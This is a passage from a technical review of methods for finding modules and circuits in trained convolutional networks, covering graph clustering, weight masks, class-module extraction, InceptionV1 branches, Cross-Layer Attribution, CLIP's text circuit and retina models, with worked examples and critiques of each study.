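The circuit searches described so far start from something the researcher has picked, such as a unit, a class or an image. Whether a whole trained network divides into modules is a separate question. A module here means a group of units that connect more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network, or that can do one task without the rest.

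Extracting a working module from a network does not prove that the network was already modular. Suppose a unit outputs $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is evidence for wheels and $x_2$ is evidence for windows. Deleting either weight leaves a perfect detector for the other feature. The two extracted modules share no weights, but the original unit passed on only the sum, from which no later layer could tell wheels from windows. To claim that the division was already there, researchers need a comparison, for example with random groups of units or with the same weights randomly rearranged.

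### Cutting a graph of channels

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone. They turned the hidden convolutional layers into a graph whose nodes are channels. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel that connects them. They then divided the channels into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and scored the division by its normalised cut:

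$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the strengths of all the links at each channel in the group. *GANC* (2011) explains that minimising the plain cut often produces many very small clusters, and dividing by volume counters this. Splitting off a single channel with only weak links adds little to the plain cut, but all its links then cross the boundary, so its term in the normalised cut is 1, the highest possible value.

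Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ feed channels $c$ and $d$. The links $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ have strength 4, and $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$ have strength 1. Divide the channels into the groups $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. Each group has a volume of 10, and the links leaving it have a total strength of 2, so the normalised cut is $0.2+0.2=0.4$. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, which is the average share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary.

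Finding the best division of a large graph takes too much computation, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate method based on the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, to divide each graph into 12 groups. Differences in the size of the weights can produce groups on their own. To account for this, they shuffled the kernels within each layer, so that the same kernels connected different pairs of channels, and divided the shuffled graphs in the same way. If a shuffle attached both strong links in the example to $a$, the lowest possible normalised cut would rise to about 1.10.

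They tested six networks trained on ImageNet against 100 shuffles each. The last two columns of the table divide the normalised cut by 12.

| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (average) | Link strength leaving a group, trained | Link strength leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
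| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, so training has left some structure in these weights. The differences are small, however, and in ResNet-50 the result is statistically clear only because the shuffles hardly differ from one another. Inception-V3 has the lowest cut, but so do its shuffles, which fits Filan and colleagues' suggestion that the low value comes from the network's parallel branches. The groups are also far from separate. In VGG-16, about two thirds of a group's link strength goes to other groups.

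Smaller convolutional networks gave less consistent results. Without regularisation (extra constraints during training), none of five networks trained on handwritten digits was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffles. The same was true of five VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose average cut of 8.19 was much higher (less clusterable) than the 3.82 of their shuffles. When Filan and colleagues trained the VGG networks with dropout and pruned 90 per cent of the weights, each was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Clusterability therefore depends on how a network is trained, and pruning is not a standard part of training.

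They also tested whether clusters form because parts of a network compute different things. They gave small convolutional networks two pictures at once, in separate input channels. In one version, the pictures came from random classes and the network had to add the two class numbers, so processing each picture separately would help. In the other, both pictures came from the same class. With pictures of clothing, three of five networks clustered more strongly than all their shuffles in the first version, and none did in the second. With digits, one network did in the first version and none in the second. After pruning, no network did in either version, so the support for this explanation is weak.

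The graph also ignores the sign of the weights, so a strong inhibitory kernel between the two chains of the dog-head circuit would pull them into one cluster, although they detect heads facing in opposite directions.

### Testing what the clusters do

Strong links within a group of channels do not show that the group performs a particular function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for this by comparing each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They clustered two graphs, one built from the weights and one in which the link between two channels is the squared rank correlation of their activations across images. Where a cluster spanned several layers, they tested its part in each layer separately.

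To measure importance, they switched off a cluster and recorded how far accuracy fell. If $x$ is the fall for a cluster and $\mu$ is the average fall for the random groups, the effect is

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

which is 1 when the two are equal. For VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the average effect was between 1.06 and 1.21, depending on how they formed the clusters. For ResNet-18 it was between 0.93 and 0.98, so a typical cluster mattered no more than a random group.

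Hod and colleagues rely mainly on another measure, the Fisher statistic, which averages the negative logarithm of each cluster's rank among the random groups. A random division scores about 0.98, and ResNet-18 scored between 1.29 and 1.42. But this measure gives extra weight to clusters that rank near the top. If half the clusters ranked above all 19 random groups and the other half ranked below all 19, the score would be about 1.86. The ResNet result is therefore evidence that a few clusters are unusually important, but not that the whole network divides into important parts. That is enough for Hod and colleagues, who want to find groups of units worth studying further.

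The clusters seem to specialise in features of the input, and they did not correspond to classes. In VGG-16, switching off a cluster did more damage overall than switching off a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. Hod and colleagues also used feature visualisation to search for a single image that excites a whole cluster. In VGG-16, they could excite clusters slightly more than random groups (an average effect of 1.04 to 1.08). This is partly expected for clusters based on correlations, since channels that fire together are easy to excite together. The result is more informative for clusters based on weights, because that clustering used no activations. None of these tests shows what a particular cluster does.

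### Masks over frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering units can miss functional modules, because two computations may pass through the same units but use different weights. They instead look for the individual weights that each subtask needs.

They first train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights. Each weight $w_i$ then gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping the weight, at first 0.9. At each step a program draws a value $b_i$ of 0 or 1 for every weight and runs the network with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$. It adjusts the numbers $l_i$ to reduce

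$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The first term measures errors on the subtask, and the second pushes the program to drop weights the subtask doesn't need. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. Fractional values would rescale weights and so change what the network computes.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, so the hidden weights were partly specialised by operation.

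A second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each pair, and the two masks hardly overlapped. When the researchers deleted every weight in the mask for the first pair, an ordinary feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that pair but stayed at 94 per cent on the second. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2 per cent on the first pair and 100 per cent on the second.

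This deletion test is good evidence that the separation existed before the masks. The program selected the first mask only to preserve the first sum, and nothing in the training prepared the remaining weights to compute the second. However, these networks were not convolutional. A convolutional layer reuses each kernel at every position by design, so the result is more relevant to duplication between channels than to duplication between places in the image.

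Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, using a simple convolutional network and a 110-layer ResNet. They fixed the output layer's mask so that the networks could still predict the missing class. In both networks, accuracy fell sharply on that class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the networks classified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against a blue background.

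So the hidden layers contain weights that one class needs and the others can do without. This is weaker evidence of a module than the test with two sums. The network can fail to recognise a class after losing a few critical connections, even if that class shares most of its processing with others. Training a mask without aeroplanes also favours deleting any weight that makes the network mistake other things for aeroplanes. The confusion of aeroplanes with birds and ships suggests that much of the processing is shared.

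### One module per class

Software engineers have a practical reason to want modules, because they could then replace a faulty part of a classifier without retraining the rest. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, turn a classifier into one yes-or-no module per class:

1. Run training images of the class through the network and remove every unit whose value is zero or less on all of them. In a convolutional layer, this means switching off individual positions, because deleting a shared weight would affect every position.
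2. Run an equal number of images from other classes and restore the units that respond to them, so that the module can also recognise what does not belong to its class.
3. Merge the outputs for all other classes into a single "other" output by averaging their weights, then work backwards and remove units that mainly serve this output.

The modules classify a new image by voting. Pan and Rajan tested ResNets with 20, 32 and 56 layers on three data sets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Recombining the modules lowered accuracy by an average of 1.77 percentage points. The loss ranged from 0.1 points for the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 (87.1 to 87.0 per cent) to 6.7 points for the 32-layer one (85.3 to 78.6 per cent).

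These results show that extraction works, but they provide little evidence about whether the network was modular. Where ReLU directly follows a layer, a unit with a value of zero or less already outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing on the images used to build the module. Most of the accuracy would therefore survive the removal of these units in any network, modular or not.

Pan and Rajan measured the overlap between each module and the full network with the Jaccard index (intersection over union). The average was 0.63, and for the data set with 200 classes it was above 0.7. If we read the index as the share of the network that a module keeps, a module for just one of those 200 classes keeps more than 70 per cent of the network on average. Any two modules that each keep 70 per cent must have at least 40 per cent of the network in common.

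How well the modules work also depends on the classes they came from. When Pan and Rajan combined two modules from the same data set to tell two classes apart, the combination did 2.5 points better on average than a network trained from scratch on those classes. When the modules came from different data sets, it did 12.06 points worse. Showing each module examples of the unfamiliar class, and removing the units responsible for that class, reduced the gap to 7.63 points. A later method in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) builds class modules from subsets of the convolution kernels. On a new task, its recombined modules were on average only 2.46 per cent less accurate than networks trained from scratch. This confirms that useful class modules can be extracted from a network, but does not show that the network was already divided into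 them.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CNN LEGO*, an early version of a method called Model LEGO, choose the components for a class by their effect on its predicted probability $y_n$. For each channel $m_d$, they add up the positive rates of change over all positions $p$:

$$a_d=\sum_{p}\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial m_{d,p}}\Big)$$

If the rates at three positions are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.6. Unlike the contributions in CODEC, this score leaves out the activation, so a channel can score highly for an image even when its activation is zero. The method keeps the filters that produce high-scoring channels and the kernels in the next layer that take those channels as input. When it assembles components from different networks, it fills the gaps with empty kernels.

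Hu and colleagues report the accuracy of the extracted components before and after one more pass through the training data:

| Network | Classes extracted | Original network | After extraction | After one more pass of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3 from CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 79.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 from CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 42.3% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
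| ResNet-50 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 51.8% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40 from CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 40 from CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 73.7% | 79.5% |

Accuracy can rise after extraction because there are fewer classes to confuse. But in ResNet-50, the components for three classes scored little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. More training raised their accuracy, but the new accuracy no longer shows what the original network contained. Components for a single class often scored 100 per cent, but a program that gave the same answer to every image would also do so.

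Hu and colleagues state that classifiers assembled from such components come close to the original accuracy without further training. But the large losses in ResNet-50 suggest that its classes depend on channels that the score leaves out. Most of Andrade and Konkle's more recent circuits for AlexNet's classes also overlapped heavily. These results, along with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters are not specific to classes, make it unlikely that convolutional networks are naturally divided into one module per class.

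### Branches built into InceptionV1

The architecture of InceptionV1 already divides its later layers into groups, so these do not need to be extracted. Each of these layers consists of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, which do not interact until the network joins their outputs at the end of the layer. The architecture leaves open whether training gives the branches different jobs. In 2021 Chelsea Voss and others argued in the Circuits series that it does, and called this branch specialisation. One of their examples was the branch with five-by-five kernels in mixed4a, which seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes.

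Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, re-examined branch specialization using learned features instead of single units, many of which are polysemantic in these layers. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Bozoukov trained one on each of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, with $k=32$ and 16 times as many features as channels. Each autoencoder covered all the branches of its layer, because Gorton had found many features spread across several of them.

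Bozoukov then measured how much of each feature's direction lies in the channels of one branch. The results support the earlier example from mixed4a. In mixed4d, colour features lie largely in a branch with one-by-one kernels. From mixed4b onwards, the five-by-five branch seems to specialise in animals, first in particular poses or positions and then, in later layers, of particular species.

These are selected examples, and Bozoukov reports no random baseline. For animal features in mixed4d, the five-by-five branch's share was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent, and one animal feature in mixed4c had about 40 per cent of its "total norm" in that branch. The branch supplies 64 of the 512 channels in mixed4c, so a direction spread evenly over all the channels would have 12.5 per cent of its squared length there, or 35 per cent of its length, since $\sqrt{1/8}\approx0.35$. Bozoukov does not specify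 which measure the figures use, so 40 per cent could be about three times the chance level or barely above it.

Bozoukov also claims that the specialisation carries over from layer to layer, which would mean that the five-by-five branches form a module spanning several layers. The architecture does not enforce this, because every branch receives the joined output of all the branches in the previous layer. In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of these features draw more on the five-by-five branch than on any other. Bozoukov found the links by removing the activations most closely related to a feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer. This shows that the features are connected, but one chain is not enough to establish that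 such links are more common within the five-by-five branches than between branches of different kinds.

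## Tests on networks whose working parts are known

Nobody knows the right way to divide InceptionV1 or a ResNet, so researchers can show that a proposed part is plausible or useful but can't check it against a correct answer. A few studies do have such an answer from another source. Rajaram and colleagues could compare their results with a circuit traced by hand and with classes they had built from known concepts. Researchers who model the retina can record from the cells that a model's hidden units might correspond to. Researchers can also train a network on data from several separate sources and check whether its parts match those sources.

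### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues call their method Cross-Layer Attribution. It starts from a set of images that show a concept and picks $k$ channels in each of several successive layers. For every channel $m$ in one layer and every channel $n$ in the next, a program averages this score over the images:

$$A_{mn}=|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

Here $a_m$ is the earlier channel's activation, and $\lVert a_n\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the later channel's activations at all positions. A channel with an activation of 2 that drives the later channel at a rate of 0.5 scores 1, while a channel with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 scores 0.1. The score is similar to a contribution, but it measures the effect on the next layer instead of on a class score, so it can trace a concept that has no class of its own. Channels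 that suppress later ones get negative scores, so the method leaves them out.

The program then builds the circuit:

1. In the first layer, it picks the $k$ channels with the highest total score over the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, it picks the $k$ channels with the highest total score from the circuit's channels in the layer before.
3. It sweeps back towards the first layer, replacing each choice with the $k$ channels that have the highest total score into the circuit's channels in the layer after.
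4. It sweeps forward again in the same way as before, and repeats both sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

The sweeps can correct a poor start, but do not always do so. Suppose $k=1$ and the first layer has two channels. Channel A has scores of 2.2, 2 and 1.8 with the three channels of the next layer, C, D and E, and channel B has scores of 5, 0 and 0. The program starts with A, whose total is higher, and then picks C. On the way back, it replaces A with B, which drives C more strongly. But if A's scores had been 2, 2.2 and 1.8, the program would have picked D, kept A because A drives D best, and stopped without finding the strongest link, from B to C.

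For the car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and had the program select five channels per layer. Each layer has about 500 channels, so the program would almost never find all four hand-picked units by chance. The agreement is informative because the Circuits researchers looked for large weights, whereas Cross-Layer Attribution uses activations and rates of change. But both methods start from cars, and any method that favours channels active for cars would probably find some of the same units.

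The hand-traced circuit is also incomplete. It includes only the three largest inputs to one unit, so it cannot show whether the program was right to add other car-selective channels. A separate test supports the larger circuit as a whole. Rajaram and colleagues replaced the activations along its paths with those from a picture of a banana and measured how much the network's predictions for sports cars changed. The change was larger than for circuits chosen by weight size, by effect on the class score or at random.

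### CatFish

For a more complete answer, Rajaram and colleagues made a data set called CatFish. They chose ten dissimilar ImageNet classes, including tabby cats, pyjamas and sports cars, and combined them into 20 paired classes, such as "tabby-pajama". To make an image, they shrank one photograph from each of the two original classes to 100 by 100 pixels and placed the photographs side by side on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. They retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images.

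Each concept appears in four classes on average, so the network usually has to recognise both pictures to classify an image correctly. For example, "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" differ only in the second picture. For each concept, the researchers ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 images that showed the concept twice, such as two tabbies, and looked for a circuit in the network's last three layers.

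They tested each circuit by cutting its first set of links. They ran an image through the network, saved the activations, and set the circuit's channels in the first of the three layers to zero. After recalculating the second layer, they restored the saved activations of every channel outside the circuit. The change could then affect the output only through the circuit's own channels in the second layer. They compared the results with those for equally large sets of channels chosen in three other ways:

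| How they chose the channels | Accuracy on classes with the concept | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer Attribution | Fell the most | Rose slightly |
| Highest activations | Fell, but much less | Rose slightly |
| Largest weights | Hardly changed | Not described |
| At random | Hardly changed | Not described |

The sets chosen by attribution shared few channels with those chosen by activation, so many of the channels most active for a concept have little effect on later layers. Melander and colleagues found the same gap between activation and effect in a ResNet.

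The test favours Cross-Layer Attribution because it cuts only the links between the chosen channels in one layer and the chosen channels in the next, which are the links that the score measures. With 1,000 channels per layer and 50 chosen in each, a random choice would affect only 0.25 per cent of the channel pairs, so it could do hardly any damage. Choosing the most active channels is a better baseline, but it does not ensure that the channels in one layer drive those in the next.

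The errors the network makes after pruning are stronger evidence. When the researchers pruned the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer. General damage to the network would have spread the probability over other classes too. This suggests that the network could still detect the loafer but not the car, as one would expect if the circuit carried the concept "sports car" for all the classes that use it.

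Rajaram and colleagues also extracted circuits for whole classes and found that the circuit for "tabby-pajama" overlapped heavily with the combined circuits for "tabby" and "pajama". They take this to mean that the network builds its classes by combining concept circuits. But some overlap is inevitable, because a picture of a tabby beside pyjamas activates the same tabby channels as a picture of two tabbies.

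CatFish does not provide a correct size for a circuit. As the researchers removed larger "tabby" circuits, the probability of the correct class fell gradually, with no clear point at which the concept disappeared. Still, the choice of channels was consistent, with an intersection over union of at least 0.85 between the old and new circuits whenever $k$ increased by one step. For a step from 50 to 55 channels, the highest possible value is about 0.91. Rajaram and colleagues consider their method's main limitation to be that every layer must have the same number of channels.

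### A text-reading circuit in CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues then applied the method to a known weakness of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. A word written in a picture can override what the picture shows, so CLIP may mistake an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" for an iPod. They asked CLIP to decide whether traffic lights were red or green, and wrote the name of the wrong colour on the test pictures.

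They found the text circuit using unrelated ImageNet photographs on which they had written "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" in various font sizes, colours and positions. The photographs contained no traffic lights, so any signal for the light's colour had to come from the text. Removing this circuit raised accuracy on the misleading pictures from 3 to 87 per cent, and affected only 6 per cent of the connections in the network's third main layer. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so the original 3 per cent means that CLIP's answers had almost always matched the text instead of the light.

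This is good evidence that the circuit carries the written colour, but weaker evidence that it reads text in general, because the researchers found and tested it with words for the same two colours. They also tried several layers and circuit sizes and do not mention choosing the best one on separate images, so 87 per cent may be slightly too high. They call the change minimally destructive but, unlike Żukowska and colleagues in their similar experiment on a transformer, do not report accuracy on pictures without misleading text.

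The result also provides little evidence about the links inside the circuit. The pseudocode sets the circuit's channels to zero in every layer but restores all the other channels to their saved values. Every channel outside the circuit is therefore unchanged in the last layer, whatever happened earlier, so the procedure has the same effect as setting only the circuit's channels in that layer to zero.

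### Hidden units and cells in the retina

In the retina, light-sensitive photoreceptors send signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way, often by inhibiting other cells. Only the ganglion cells send output to the brain. Bipolar and amacrine cells are interneurons. A model of the retina has hidden units in roughly the same place, between the image and the ganglion cells.

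In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict how ganglion cells in salamander retinas respond to moving natural images. Each network has two convolutional layers of eight channels and a final layer with one output per recorded cell. Each first-layer filter covers an area of the image over the last 400 milliseconds. For 26 cells in three retinas, the networks predicted responses to new images nearly as accurately as the cells' variability allowed.

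A network can predict the right output without computing it as the retina does, so the researchers also checked the hidden units. They used recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They showed the networks the flickering checkerboard that those retinas had been shown. For each recorded cell, they searched both hidden layers for the unit with the most similar response. They used each unit's value before ReLU because the voltage in the body of a bipolar cell also comes before the retina's next strong threshold.

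The search covers 15,776 units, counting every position, so the best match will always look better than a typical one. To judge how good a match should be, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also looked for each recorded interneuron's best match among the other interneurons. The cells lay at different places relative to the checkerboard, so the researchers fitted a small model to each cell and moved the model to the right place. The best matches between units and cells were about as close as those between cells. The networks had learned only from ganglion cells, so this agreement is evidence that their hidden units resemble parts of the retina.

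The agreement has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that one layer of the network corresponds to bipolar cells and the other to amacrine cells, and some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer. In the retina, bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells, but in the network every signal passes through the second layer. Most of the recorded interneurons were OFF cells, which respond when the light dims, so the recordings provide less evidence about ON cells, which respond when it brightens.

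The networks also reproduced several effects that earlier experiments had found with flashes, gratings and moving bars, although the training images contained none of these. They did not reproduce one effect, a response to objects that move against their background, but networks trained on films of swimming fish did, which suggests that the earlier training images lacked the necessary motion.

### Explaining what the retina does

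Recording from an interneuron shows what activates it, but not how it affects the cells it connects to. In Lehky and Sejnowski's terms, the recordings tested the units' receptive fields but not their projective fields. Explanations of how the units work together to produce an effect therefore need separate evidence.

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, proposed explanations of this kind using an earlier version of the model. They applied integrated gradients to the units of the first layer, calculated before ReLU, and wrote the firing rate $r$ of a ganglion cell as

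$$r=\sum_{c,x,y} G_{cxy}\,(W_c * s)_{xy}$$

Here $(W_c * s)_{xy}$ is the response of channel $c$'s filter to the stimulus $s$ at one position. $G_{cxy}$ is the average rate at which the firing rate changes with that response as the stimulus rises from plain grey to full strength. Because the filters are linear, a straight path through the stimuli is also a straight path through these responses. The choice of path therefore doesn't affect the contributions here, though it can in a deeper layer.

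The sum has 10,368 terms. When the whole screen flashes, every unit in a channel gives the same response, so the terms reduce to one per channel, or eight in all. For a moving bar there are 288, one for each channel and horizontal position. Tanaka and colleagues kept only the channels with large contributions and built a smaller model from them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later repeated the analysis on their own networks. The two groups overlap, but they did not always reach the same explanation:

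| Effect | What ganglion cells do | Tanaka and colleagues | Maheswaranathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | Respond earlier to a larger change in light | Slow ON inhibition cuts off fast OFF excitation | Delayed inhibition cuts off excitation within both the ON and the OFF pathways |
| Motion reversal | Fire together at a fixed delay after a moving bar turns back | One channel causes the burst and another cuts it off, more strongly for distant reversals | Delayed inhibition, stronger for distant reversals, cuts off the burst |
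| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity ahead in the direction of a moving bar | Inhibition cuts off the activity that lags behind | Excitation and inhibition overlap in time, but their different shapes shift the activity forward |
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire strongly when a regular series of flashes stops | One OFF and two ON channels | At least two OFF pathways and one ON pathway |

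Tanaka and colleagues note that their first three explanations are consistent with earlier theories and experiments, but this kind of support can be weak. In an earlier experiment on latency coding, the OFF pathway still responded sooner to stronger stimuli after researchers blocked the ON pathway with a drug. Inhibition from the ON pathway therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Tanaka and colleagues considered it consistent with all existing experimental facts. The later explanation accounts for this result because it allows inhibition within the OFF pathway.

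The explanation of the omitted stimulus response was new. When a regular series of flashes stops, the retina responds with a burst of activity, which comes later if the flashes were further apart. One earlier theory relied on bipolar cells adjusting to the rhythm of the flashes, but recordings suggest that they do not. Another could explain why the burst starts later but not why it peaks later.

In the smaller model of Tanaka and colleagues, the burst combines an early channel and a late one. The early channel adds up several past flashes, so it is strong only when they come quickly, while the late channel depends only on the last flash. The early channel makes the burst peak earlier when the flashes are close together, but when they are far apart, mainly the late channel remains and the burst peaks later. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar shift between two channels, and three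 pathways were enough to reproduce the main features of the response.

The two studies still disagree about which channels are ON and which are OFF, perhaps partly because they label channels differently. Tanaka and colleagues classify a channel by its final effect on the ganglion cell, so a channel that responds to dimming but inhibits the cell counts as ON. In their analysis of latency coding, Maheswaranathan and colleagues classify channels by their own response to light. The networks may also have learned different solutions. Both groups present the mechanism as a hypothesis for future experiments, which could test it by silencing one kind of bipolar cell and recording whether the timing of the burst changes. The later version of the mechanism depends on an ON cell, the type that the interneuron recordings cover least well.

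*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a study of the mouse retina, describes this work as explaining how complex responses emerge from simpler ones within retinal circuits, but so far the work has explained only how they emerge in the network.

### Changing receptive fields

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also sorted moments in the image sequence into four groups according to which channels contributed to the response. Natural images produced a wider range of these groups than a random checkerboard did. Each moment belonged to only one group, whereas CODEC, which Melander and colleagues applied to a similar model in 2026, allows several modes to be active at once.

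The model predicts up to 17 ganglion cells, so CODEC needed a single number to serve as the target. Melander and colleagues mainly used surprisal, a measure of how unusual the cells' joint response is. With $x$ as the list of firing rates, $\mu$ as their averages and $\Sigma$ as the matrix of how they vary together, surprisal rises with

$$(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose two cells each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The expression is about 4.4 if both fire 2 above their averages, but 40 if one fires 2 above and the other 2 below, because the cells usually rise and fall together. A positive contribution therefore makes the joint response more unusual, but it may not make a particular cell fire.

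Different modes drove the ganglion cells at different times. The researchers grouped the cells by the modes that drove them and found three groups, which were much the same whether they used the first or the second hidden layer. They also examined each cell's instantaneous receptive field, the pattern of light that would most increase its firing at that moment. Different cells could have similar patterns when a single mode was active. With several modes active, the pattern changed with the combination, ranging from a simple centre and surround to stripes and textures.

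A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a ganglion cell adds two hidden units that look at three neighbouring points, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1-s_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s_3-s_2)$$

If only the first unit is active, the cell's receptive field is $(1,-1,0)$, which responds most to an edge. If both are active, it is $(1,-2,1)$, which responds most to a dark centre with light on either side. Receptive fields can change this way in any network with ReLU, so the change is not evidence for modes. CODEC also proposes which groups of units cause the change.

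Earlier recordings support part of this account. Some ganglion cells in those recordings quickly stopped responding to dimming and started responding to brightening, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw the same switch in their networks. The modes themselves have no such support, since Melander and colleagues made no new recordings. They describe the modes as a source of testable hypotheses about which interneurons drive the ganglion cells together.

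### Planting separate parts in the data

Researchers can decide in advance what a network's parts should be by training it on artificial data. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, made three small, unconnected networks with random weights, each with two hidden layers of 15 units. They fed random inputs to all three and recorded the outputs with a little noise. Then they trained a single fully connected network, not a convolutional one, on the combined data, with nothing to indicate which inputs and outputs belonged together.

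To find the parts, they described every hidden unit by a list of effects. They replaced each input by its average and measured how much the unit's output changed, then replaced the unit by its average and measured how much each of the network's outputs changed. They put these lists into a matrix $V$, with one row per unit, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$V \approx TU$$

Each row of $U$ is a part, described by the inputs it uses and the outputs it affects. Each row of $T$ gives each part's share in one unit. Units from different layers can belong to the same part, because a unit's list does not depend on its layer.

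The method found three parts, each mainly linking the inputs and outputs of one of the three original networks, so it can recover a known division. But Watanabe and colleagues judged the match from diagrams and gave no score for it. The method also needs the number of parts in advance. They knew the right number here, but nobody knows it for an ordinary network, and the factorisation will return as many parts as the researcher asks for.

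The list of effects also loses information that could matter in a less tidy network. Suppose a unit responds equally to two unrelated inputs and affects two outputs equally, so its list is $(1,1,1,1)$. The unit might compute the sum of the inputs or their difference, and the list would be the same because it omits the sign of each effect. Watanabe and colleagues add that the parts their method finds do not show which input values lead to which output values.

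### When the network ignores the planted structure

Structure in the data need not become structure in the network. Suppose the correct outputs are $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=x_2$, two tasks with nothing in common. A network could use one hidden unit for each, but it could also compute

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad y_1=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2),\qquad y_2=\tfrac12(h_1-h_2)$$

The network's outputs are perfect, yet both hidden units use both inputs and affect both outputs. A method that found no division here would describe the network correctly, even though the data has separate parts. So when a method fails to recover parts planted in the data, the method may be at fault, or the network may not have learned those parts separately.

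Training can make the separate solution more likely. Watanabe and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the weights, which favors the separate solution in this example because its total weight is 4, compared with about 5.7 for the best-scaled mixed solution. Training an ordinary classifier may not favor keeping the three tasks apart in this way. The effect can also be unreliable, since only some of the networks in Filan and colleagues' experiments with two unrelated pictures formed clear clusters.

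CatFish has a similar advantage. Its ten concepts were already ImageNet classes, so InceptionV1 had learned to tell them apart before the researchers retrained it. They also chose dissimilar concepts and placed the pictures apart on a plain background. Ordinary photographs of huskies and wolves share fur, ears and often snow, so removing a circuit for one would probably affect the other.

The retina models are trained on a real biological system, but they have only 16 hidden channels, and the cells they imitate are physically separate. A large ResNet has thousands of channels and no corresponding cells to record from. A method that finds sensible parts in the retina model could fail in the ResNet, especially if superposition spreads features over many channels.

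Researchers can write the parts directly into a network's weights, as the Circuits researchers did when they rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. They then know the correct division without having to infer what the network has learned. But hand-written weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a network trained on photographs.

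## Repeated runs and mathematical results on stability and uniqueness

When no correct division is known, researchers can repeat a search and see whether they get the same parts. They can change the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the example images or the method. If the parts change while the network stays the same, at least some of them come from the procedure. Getting the same parts each time proves less, because a program that always returned channels 1 to 10 would also pass this test.

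### When two factorisations fit equally well

Some disagreement follows from the mathematics. Suppose a factorisation rebuilds a table of activations exactly as $A=UW$, where each row of $W$ is a part and $U$ holds the amounts. For any square matrix $M$ that has an inverse,

$$A = UW = (UM)(M^{-1}W)$$

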